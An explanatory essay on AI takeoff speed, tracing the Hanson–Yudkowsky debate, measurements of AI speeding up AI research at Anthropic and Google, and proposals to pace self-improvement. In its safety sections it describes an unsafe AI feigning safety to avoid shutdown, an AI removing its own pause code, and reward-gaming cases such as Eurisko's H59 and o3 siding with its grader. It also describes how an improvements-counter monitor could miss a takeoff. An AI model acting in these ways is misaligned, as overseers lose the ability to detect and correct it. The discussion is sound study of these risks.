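Hanson applied the same idea to minds by separating "architecture" from "content". A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is the many small parts that developers can add or replace separately. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share content and standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A local takeoff would need one project to have a rapid series of powerful insights into architecture.

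Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this was far too little for it to take over the world. Because the world has several billion people, he estimated that an AI would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person to do so, or about 33 doublings from human level. He also expected the AI to start well below human level.

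Yudkowsky thought the AI would need much less. He guessed that a hundredfold to millionfold improvement would take it from the critical point to nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything from molecules. If the figure were a millionfold, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough. Yudkowsky also rejected measuring a mind in numbers of people, since four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human but can't do what one human can.

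Hanson's other main argument was that innovations leak to competitors. The first living things left no trace of any rival form of life, and humans left other apes far behind. Farming and industry spread their gains more widely because neighbours could copy a farm or a factory, whereas chimpanzees couldn't copy human culture. He expected AI to be much closer to farming and industry in this respect, with one project's innovations spreading to others.

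Trade also limits how far a firm can go alone. In a 1999 essay, Hanson criticised futurists for imagining space colonies, nanotechnology and AI projects that were far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. A real project buys its chips and electricity and relies on other people's research, so it can't improve most of what it depends on. Its success also enriches its suppliers.

### The race to emulate a brain

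Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be scanned human brains run as software, which he called emulations or "ems". In 2008 he put them two to six decades away. He used them to work through how a race might go:

1. An emulation project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but no investors who could raise that much would believe in it.
2. When the cost falls below a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes.
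3. One group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative but very expensive to run. Money pours into rival projects. There are few ways to emulate a brain, so the leader is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead.
4. The groups compete to cut costs. A few insights bring large savings, but most of the savings come from many small improvements.
5. Some group starts to sell emulations once they cost well below the wages of the people they copy. Selling may leak secrets, but the revenue is too large to resist.

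The leader in this scenario might make trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson didn't see how either could take over the world unless a powerful cartel or world government already existed.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought emulations would make such a cartel easy to form. A project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, which would all start with the same aims. They could work at high speed on better emulations and buy up computers in many countries. He also doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm.

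Hanson replied that twins fight and ideological movements split, so copies of one person might not stay united for long. But Shulman's copies only need to agree until their project has a decisive lead, and the project could keep restoring them from saved versions. Shulman's objection applies to any AI that runs as software. A firm could copy its best researcher a million times instead of hiring strangers who might take its secrets elsewhere.

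### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky agreed that a firm that buys its tools from others usually can't pull far ahead. He expected this to change as a project took over more of its own supply chain. When a laboratory announces a 50% better battery, little happens, because someone still has to work out how to manufacture it. If every country could rebuild its weapons within minutes, the same announcement might cause a military crisis.

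Yudkowsky illustrated the effect on research with emulations that run at 10,000 times human speed. A team that gets a faster version 50 minutes before its rivals gains almost a year of thinking time. It may find further improvements in that year and use them at once, because the researchers run on the software they are improving. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that races become less stable when each improvement speeds up the search for the next, though he didn't expect this future to happen.

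He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two AIs with identical code might each form their own concept of an apple after seeing one, and their later thoughts about apples would then be in different internal languages. AIs with different designs would find it harder still. In 2008, people who wrote a new AI program sometimes bought data for it, but not knowledge that another program had already processed. The designs he saw at conferences on general AI had so little in common that he could hardly imagine any two of them exchanging such knowledge.

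The same problem would affect improvements to code. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for a differently built AI. To adopt a rival's improvement, an AI might have to work out what the change was for and re-engineer it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do this could already do AI research, so a takeoff would probably have started before trade between AIs became easy.

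Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then converge. Early cars, for instance, included steam-powered ones. He thought that commercial developers would care more about compatibility than the visionaries at conferences did, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

Yudkowsky didn't find this outcome reassuring, even if Hanson was right about it. AIs that traded freely with one another could still leave people behind, because nobody can install a software improvement in a human brain. He thought it was much easier to argue that no single AI would outrun the others than to argue that AIs as a group wouldn't outrun humanity.

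### The argument over Cyc

Cyc was the clearest test of Hanson's emphasis on content. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. He and his team therefore set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as statements in a formal language, until the program had enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself. They changed Cyc's design only when new content required it.

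Hanson called this a reasonable plan. Cyc had gathered far more integrated knowledge than any other project, and he expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed. He added that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, so it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky thought almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string of letters and seeing what the AI could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Cyc might still count, or check simple sets of statements for contradictions, but he thought nothing else in it would show any grasp of the world. He said he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon.

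Hanson objected that a person whose words were all replaced with random strings couldn't hold a conversation either. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to start.

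Language models have since shown that both men were partly right. Such a model represents words as arbitrary numbers and learns how to use them from an enormous amount of text. Yudkowsky was right that typing in facts was a poor way to produce understanding, but text turned out to carry far more usable knowledge than his criticism of Cyc suggested, once a program could learn from it.

### What they said later

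Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, and neither changed his mind. Yudkowsky argued that powerful insights into mental architecture remained undiscovered, partly because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Hanson answered that this correlation could come from brain chemistry, or from clever people having children together, and didn't show that clever people's brains had a special design. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power. He wrote that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more intensively.

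In 2013 Hanson accepted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be new, but he argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had sped up greatly only three times. He thought better ways of sharing innovations had mainly caused each speedup, and that the gains had been spread more equally each time. Three cases are very few from which to infer a trend, and Hanson partly acknowledged this by calling the evidence useful but weak.

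Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, his book about a world of emulations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a typical local takeoff, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its system. Hanson was still arguing against the scenario of a small team with one big idea, which is narrower than local takeoff in general.

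Yudkowsky said in 2021 that history had treated him better than Hanson.

### How their claims have fared

Yudkowsky was closer to being right about emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while trained neural networks already do much of the work that Hanson imagined for ems. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. His forecast is less relevant, but much of his economic reasoning doesn't depend on brain scans. AI companies do compete to make digital workers cheaper, and they sell access to these workers instead of hiding them until they can take over the world.

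Hanson's record on content is more mixed. Nobody built a leading AI on Cyc's hand-entered statements. But Hanson used "content" to mean not only facts but anything that helps a mind decide what to pay attention to, and he said an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity had already learned. Training on human writing gives an AI roughly that inheritance. He was wrong about how it would happen, because he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Human writing is much richer than raw sensory data, but the method that worked was closer to the one he dismissed than to Cyc.

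Yudkowsky was no better at predicting how AI would be built. He thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, that architecture depended mostly on deep insight, and that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person. In a December 2008 post, he mocked the hope that neural networks would work without anyone understanding how. Developers then built language models that nobody fully understands, using far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hanson's 2011 emphasis on content and computing power fits those models better.

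Good architecture mattered too, but Google researchers published the transformer and their rivals were soon using it, as Hanson would have expected. Developers still can't simply copy a skill from one model's weights into a differently built model, which supports Yudkowsky's point about internal languages. But they can train one model on another's answers, so ordinary human language serves as the common language that he thought AIs would lack. Improvements to the software around a model can transfer between models even more easily, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did.

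The high cost of leading models is evidence against a takeoff that starts unnoticed in a small laboratory. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI would need only a few programmers to teach it and, later, a large store of electronic data. When Hanson suggested that the world could destroy an AI that was visible halfway through a two-year takeoff, Yudkowsky replied that projects had kept secrets for that long before. A company can still keep a research result secret, but data centres that cost billions of dollars are hard to hide.

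High costs also weaken part of Hanson's case. He imagined dozens of groups entering the race once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Companies have been able to spend far more than that, partly because each model helped persuade investors to fund the next. Few groups can afford to spend that much, and with fewer competitors, one group's lead matters more.

So far, no project has got far ahead of the others. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. These gaps fit Hanson's guess that a leader would be at most about a year ahead. Public models are incomplete evidence, though, because the leading laboratories also have stronger ones they haven't released.

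### What could change if AI does the research

Some of the dispute is now settled. Machine learning arrived before brain emulation, systems that learned their content outperformed those with hand-entered content, and the main methods spread quickly between large, well-funded rivals. But people still did or directed much of the research during this time, so this doesn't settle what would happen to one project's lead if AI did most of the research.

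METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much a lead matters. At the recent doubling time of 131 days, the leader's time horizon is about 2.6 times as long as that of a developer six months behind. If AI progressed ten times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, the ratio would be about 16,000. If the delay also shrank tenfold, to about 18 days, the ratio would still be about 2.6.

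Hanson's view therefore requires copying to speed up along with research. Part of it probably would, since a follower's AIs could help it work out what the leader had done, and a result is often easier to reproduce once someone has shown it is possible. But the follower's AIs would be weaker than the leader's, and some delays, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, might hardly shrink.

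Leaks could also become rarer. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. If AIs made most of the discoveries inside one company, fewer people would know about them, and the AIs wouldn't leave to join a rival. Rivals could still learn from the company's products, but only after their release. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own research, but it would give up the income that Hanson thought no leader could resist.

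## Limits set by human work, computing power and experiments

No AI yet runs a leading laboratory's research by itself, so the speed of the improvement loop still depends on human work, the supply of chips and how long experiments take. Good expected a period like this, with people and machines working closely together. It would end at what Bostrom called the crossover, when the AI begins to supply most of the effort to improve itself.

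### The crossover

Before the crossover, a project speeds up mainly by hiring people or buying equipment. After it, each improvement also increases the effort that goes into the next one. This is why the crossover matters so much to his case for a fast takeoff.

It is hard to say when a laboratory has reached this point, because people and AI do different parts of the same work. Suppose an AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code and a few people decide what it should work on. Measured by lines of code, the laboratory passed this point long ago. But losing the AI would only slow the laboratory down, whereas it might stop making useful progress if it lost the people.

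Comparing speeds avoids some of this confusion. If a laboratory improves its models twice as fast with AI as its staff could without it, half of its progress depends on AI. On this measure, the crossover comes at a twofold speed-up, whatever share of the code AI writes. But nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI, so researchers have to estimate the speed-up.

AI can do much of the work of research without making the whole process much faster. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, notes that AI is already integral to research at the leading companies and that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is on the way.

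### How much speed partial automation gives

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI then does 90 days of that work 50 times as fast, in 1.8 days, but people still need 10 days for the rest. The whole project now takes 11.8 days, so it is only about 8.5 times as fast as before.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

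*overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)*

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 50 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 50 times | No limit |

Human work took up a tenth of the original project but takes up 85% of the shortened one. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than a day, while halving the time spent on human work would save five days.

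People usually cite this rule as a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but it also gives a reason to expect a late acceleration. If an AI works 50 times as fast as humans, automating the first 90% of a laboratory's work would bring the laboratory to about 8.5 times its original speed. Automating the last 10% would bring it to 50 times, a further increase of about sixfold. This would fit Yudkowsky's view that the pace just before full automation is a poor guide to the pace just after it, provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, held the work back.

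Google has given a real example of a small gain from partial automation. In 2025 its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, made one important component of Gemini's software 23% faster, but total training time fell by only about 1%, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). These figures imply that the component took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

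Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but in practice people change what they work on. When code takes less effort to write, they build tools that hadn't seemed worth the effort before. These tools are therefore of some use, but less than one would expect from the volume of new code. A laboratory in a hurry can also reduce the amount of human work by checking less.

### Chips, training runs and experiments

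An AI that did all the thinking would still have to test its ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and 5% of the experiments lead to an improvement. A million AI researchers could propose far more experiments but could still run only 100 a week. They could choose better ones, and if 20% then succeeded, progress would be four times as fast. Even if they chose so well that every experiment succeeded, progress would be only 20 times as fast. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

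The laboratory has ways around this limit. If better software halves the computing power that an experiment needs, the laboratory can run 200 a week on the same chips. It can also experiment on small models, though some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Eventually it has to train a full-sized model, which can take months. This sets a minimum time for each generation that more thinking can't easily remove.

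Experiments outside a computer are harder to speed up. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the journalist Peter Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the lab. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing the work their agents did overnight. Checking results could then become the slow step. AI research is easier to speed up than biology because most of its experiments are programs. The main exception is chip-making, where engineers must build and test physical equipment.

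### The argument from spare hardware

Bostrom also argued that computing power could make a takeoff more sudden. If software is the hard part of building a human-level AI, chips may be plentiful by the time someone solves it. The AI's developers could then run thousands of copies at once, or run one much faster. If each copy needed 10 chips and the developers could rent a million, they could have 100,000 copies almost immediately. Bostrom called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He described a similar "content overhang", in which an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything on the internet.

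The obvious reply is that developers would have used extra chips and the internet before their AI reached human level. Extra chips help a weak AI too, so a company that could cheaply get a thousand times as many wouldn't wait. It also wouldn't wait to use the internet, because AIs become more capable partly by reading.

The reply has held up well. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text while the models were still poor at most things, and they bought chips as fast as they could find a use for them. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A large overhang is still possible if a new ability suddenly makes a useless resource useful, as learning to read makes a library useful, but then one would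 have to explain why the ability appeared suddenly.

Every new model creates a smaller overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 10, the same chips can run 10,000 copies when training ends. The first AI able to do a researcher's whole job would therefore probably arrive in large numbers. The number of researchers would jump once, and progress after that would depend on how much each improvement helped produce the next.

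Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, describe a more gradual version in the paper *From AGI to ASI*. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), they argue that growth in computing power could produce superintelligence even if no single model surpassed human level. If the number of copies of a model grew tenfold each year, 1,000 would become 100 million in five years. The researchers count a system as superintelligent if it can do roughly what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. Whether 100 million copies could do that much depends on how well they could divide up the work, since a large group may be no better than a small team at a problem that needs one good idea.

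### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. The figures are about the company's own staff and its model, Claude.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The 80% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remainder comes from automatic tools rather than people.

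In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with working without AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed as badly.

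A third measurement doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs will become 52 times as fast. The comparisons between models and with the human researcher are more informative.

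The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is compatible with much larger gains on some tasks. By Amdahl's law, if Claude sped up about three-quarters of a researcher's work 50-fold and didn't help with the rest, the researcher would be about 4 times as fast overall.

Much of the remaining work is deciding what to do. To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated the model's choice as better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

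Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice was poor, so 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than its researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher chose well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, Claude would win about 42% of the time overall, but nobody knows the real mix. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both figures come from the same cases. With 129 cases, though, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

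Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a common risk with small experiments.

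Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Claude can do some of the reviewing. A retrospective test found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

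Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude can do most of that, the argument goes, so people would spend their time on the small fraction of work that sets the direction. This is a good argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for continued acceleration. If setting the direction remained 5% of the original work and AI didn't help people do it faster, research could never become more than 20 times as fast.

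### What Google DeepMind found

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The News International reports that AI wrote over 75% of the production code at Google's laboratory, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, so AI finished only a small minority by itself.

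Google's finding is consistent with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic mostly measured particular tasks and the output of individual researchers, while Google asked whether the laboratory as a whole was progressing faster. If training runs, reviews and waiting for chips caused most of the delay, researchers could each produce several times as much while their models improved at nearly the old rate. The two companies may also differ in how well their models do research or how much their staff rely on them.

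A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal points out that "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation, and that the interview included no figure for how much AI had helped. Earlier in November, Kavukcuoglu had said that AI agents controlled only part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini generation, and that people still decided the direction.

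Some of the difference may come from timing. Argon was the first of four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu could consider the three later models. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also broad. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it even for cases where people still do almost all the work. In this sense, AI's help could be a major factor without much changing the overall pace. The October finding is stronger evidence because it is specifically about speed, though it may already be slightly out of date.

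### Would a shortage of chips stop a software explosion?

If AI multiplies the amount of research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the effect depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists often model this with a formula that combines the two:

*speed of progress = (½C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>*

*C* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, both measured against today's level, so each starts at 1. Giving them equal weight is only an assumption, to keep the example simple. The number *ρ* (rho) is higher when one can more easily replace the other. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *C* times *L*. Here is the speed of progress if computing power stays at today's level:

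| *ρ* | 4 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 266 | No limit |

When *ρ* is negative, progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are. The maximum may still be high. At 5.7 times the present pace, a decade of progress would take less than two years.

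The first column is the most relevant to the present evidence because it assumes four times the labour, roughly what Anthropic's staff reported. Progress in that column is between 1.6 and 2.3 times as fast in every row, so even a perfect measurement of today's speed-up would be of little use in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff from 2014 to 2024 as the relative cost of the two changed. When they counted all research computing power alike, labour seemed able to replace it. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes each full-sized experiment require more computing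 power, labour and computing power seemed to be needed together. The answer thus depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which can't be determined from data on four companies.

Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 essay for Forethought that chips would probably limit a software explosion only in its later stages. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so *C* in effect grows along with *L*. This helps less if every important experiment has to be run at the scale of the latest model.

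A laboratory could learn more from a direct test, such as giving some of its teams a tenth of their usual computing power for several months and measuring how much less they discovered. The supply of chips won't stay fixed in the real world. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, energy and the electricity grid among the factors that could stall progress, but it considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet.

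### What the figures mean for the early claims

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's results were modest because his tools helped with too little of the work. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time fits that explanation. Coding agents differ because they now do a large part of the work that AI researchers used to do themselves.

Minsky's threshold for self-improvement included the ability to recognise an improvement. Claude does this very well when someone supplies the test, as the 52-fold speed-up shows. It is less reliable at deciding what is worth testing, so people still do part of what Minsky thought a machine would have to do for itself.

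Christiano expected AI to speed up human researchers for some time before it replaced them, and Anthropic's figures support this. The figures don't show what will happen when AI takes over the last human tasks.

Both companies have passed Bostrom's crossover if it is measured in lines of code. If it is measured as a doubling of the speed of progress, Google's October finding implies that Google had not reached it. Anthropic may be close, since a fourfold rise in research labour multiplies the speed of progress by 1.6 to 2.3 in the simple model above. But the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate and is probably too high.

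## Why speed mattered for safety, and proposals to slow self-improvement

Early writers on AI safety cared about the speed of takeoff mainly because it determines how long people have to correct their mistakes. Suppose a team needs three weeks to notice a fault in an AI, find the cause and repair it. If the AI takes five years to go from human level to a level where nobody could stop it, the team has time for more than 80 repairs. If it takes two weeks, the team can't finish even one, so the AI's goals have to be right before takeoff begins.

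### From Good's proviso to "get it right the first time"

Good saw that a machine's goals mattered well before anyone connected them with the speed of self-improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring about Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings". In his 1965 argument, he kept only the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This relies on the machine to solve part of the control problem, so it works only if people already have good reason to trust its advice. Good expected an intelligence explosion, but he didn't argue that its speed would rule out a second attempt if the first failed.

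In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that AI designers should plan for a fast takeoff. "Friendly" describes an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. He wrote that a cautious forecaster assumes takeoff will last months or years and that someone can always pull the plug on the first version, but a cautious engineer assumes it will last weeks or hours and so has to "get it right the first time", with no errors that people can't recover from. He compared this to building a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue estimate assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly in heavy trucks. Goals that survive a hard takeoff should also survive a soft one, but the reverse may not be true. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so planning for one was more than a safety margin to him.

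Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the first AI able to do AI research as people do might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. It might also have to make a million changes to its own code in sequence without a catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Reducing the total risk to 1% would require each change to be a hundred times safer.

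### Slow takeoffs that end badly and fast ones that end well

Extra time helps only if people can see what needs repairing. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. The makers would then see nothing wrong and make no repairs, even if they had time for many.

A slow takeoff also gives more developers time to build powerful AI. If ten of them each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. And some dangers don't come from an AI's goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades of scientific and technological development happening within years or months, and treats an AI takeover as only one of the challenges this would bring.

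A fast takeoff could end well if the AI's goals were right at the start. Yudkowsky hoped for this in 2001, when he imagined a Friendly AI that would guide humanity safely through the change. Speed would even help in that case, because careless rivals would have less time to catch up.

These objections show that speed doesn't settle the outcome, but it still matters because people learn from weaker systems. For example, the experiment that found OpenAI's o3 increasingly siding with its grader used a model far too weak to take over the world. Nobody would have had time to design that experiment during a two-week takeoff.

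### The controlled ascent

Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to slow a takeoff even if it began unexpectedly. He pointed out that when Lenat first switched on Eurisko, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even though they thought this extremely unlikely. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

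He also worried that an AI's ability could get ahead of the work on its goals. In his view, the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and how well it can rewrite its own code, neither of which is connected to how good its goals are. He proposed a temporary delay, which he called a "controlled ascent", to let the programmers catch up.

The simplest version is an "improvements counter". Yudkowsky imagined a program like Eurisko that makes about 1,000 improvements on an average day. An improvement is any new rule, better rule, useful discovery or successful adjustment of a setting. If the program makes 50,000 in 24 hours, something unusual is happening, and it should stop and page its programmers. It should check the total after every improvement, because on a fast computer it could improve a great deal in an hour.

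He preferred a version that counts only the improvements that nobody has approved. The programmers press a switch to confirm that the program still looked all right half an hour ago, which clears everything up to that point. If they do this every evening, the alarm should never go off in normal use. They could also take a two-week holiday, since 14 ordinary days would add only about 14,000 improvements. For an AI of middling intelligence, the full set of triggers looks like this:

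| Improvements nobody has approved | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down, in case the AI hasn't |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for automatic learning that continues after the AI stops deliberately improving itself. During the pause, the programmers inspect the changes and update the AI's goals and safeguards to match its new abilities. They may also add an explanation of why it should improve slowly, or write features that let it keep running without improving. Then they approve the changes and restart it. Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, but he thought programmers should be awake and present for any rapid improvement.

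### Why the AI would comply

A primitive program would pause its self-improvement because ordinary code made it, but it wouldn't understand that code and might delete it as a bug. A more mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement for eight hours and see this as a problem to fix. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain point the AI itself has to want the pause.

He tried to derive that wish from the AI's main goal. A Friendly AI values self-improvement because it expects to do more good later. If its makers have taught it that too much improvement without outside guidance could damage its goals, it will judge that further improvement after 50,000 unapproved changes is more likely to do harm than good. In his illustration, the value of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first threshold and to −10,000 at the second. Only further growth loses value,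 so the AI has no reason to undo the improvements it has already made.

This works only if the AI accepts that its goals may be mistaken and that its programmers know something it doesn't. A superintelligent AI might predict everything they would say, and would then learn nothing new from hearing it. Yudkowsky thought a controlled ascent was possible only before the AI reached that point. He also doubted that any sensible set of goals could justify a permanent delay, or a string of short delays that the AI had come to see as a loss of nerve. He called the counter a "makeshift safeguard" and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

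### What the counter would miss

The counter measures how many improvements the AI makes, not how large they are. If 50,000 changes each made the AI 0.001% better, it would be about 65% better when the alarm went off. If it found ten insights that each doubled its ability, it would be about 1,000 times as capable, but the counter would read only 10. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff driven by the quality of improvements, but he thought it gave 90% of the benefit for 10% of the effort.

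False credit causes the opposite error. A counter that used Eurisko's scores would have rated its rule H59 as valuable, although H59 put its own name on other rules' discoveries. Yudkowsky also mentioned improvements that build up in "hidden corners", and he hoped an AI that understood the purpose of the pause would point these out itself. The measurement then depends on the AI's cooperation, which is the thing most in doubt.

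Neural networks make counting even harder, because nobody can say which of the weight changes in a training run are improvements. Anyone counting improvements today would have to use test scores, which are noisy and incomplete.

### The proposals of 2026

AI companies' own staff revived the idea of slowing self-improvement in 2026. On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself, because competition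 discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had.

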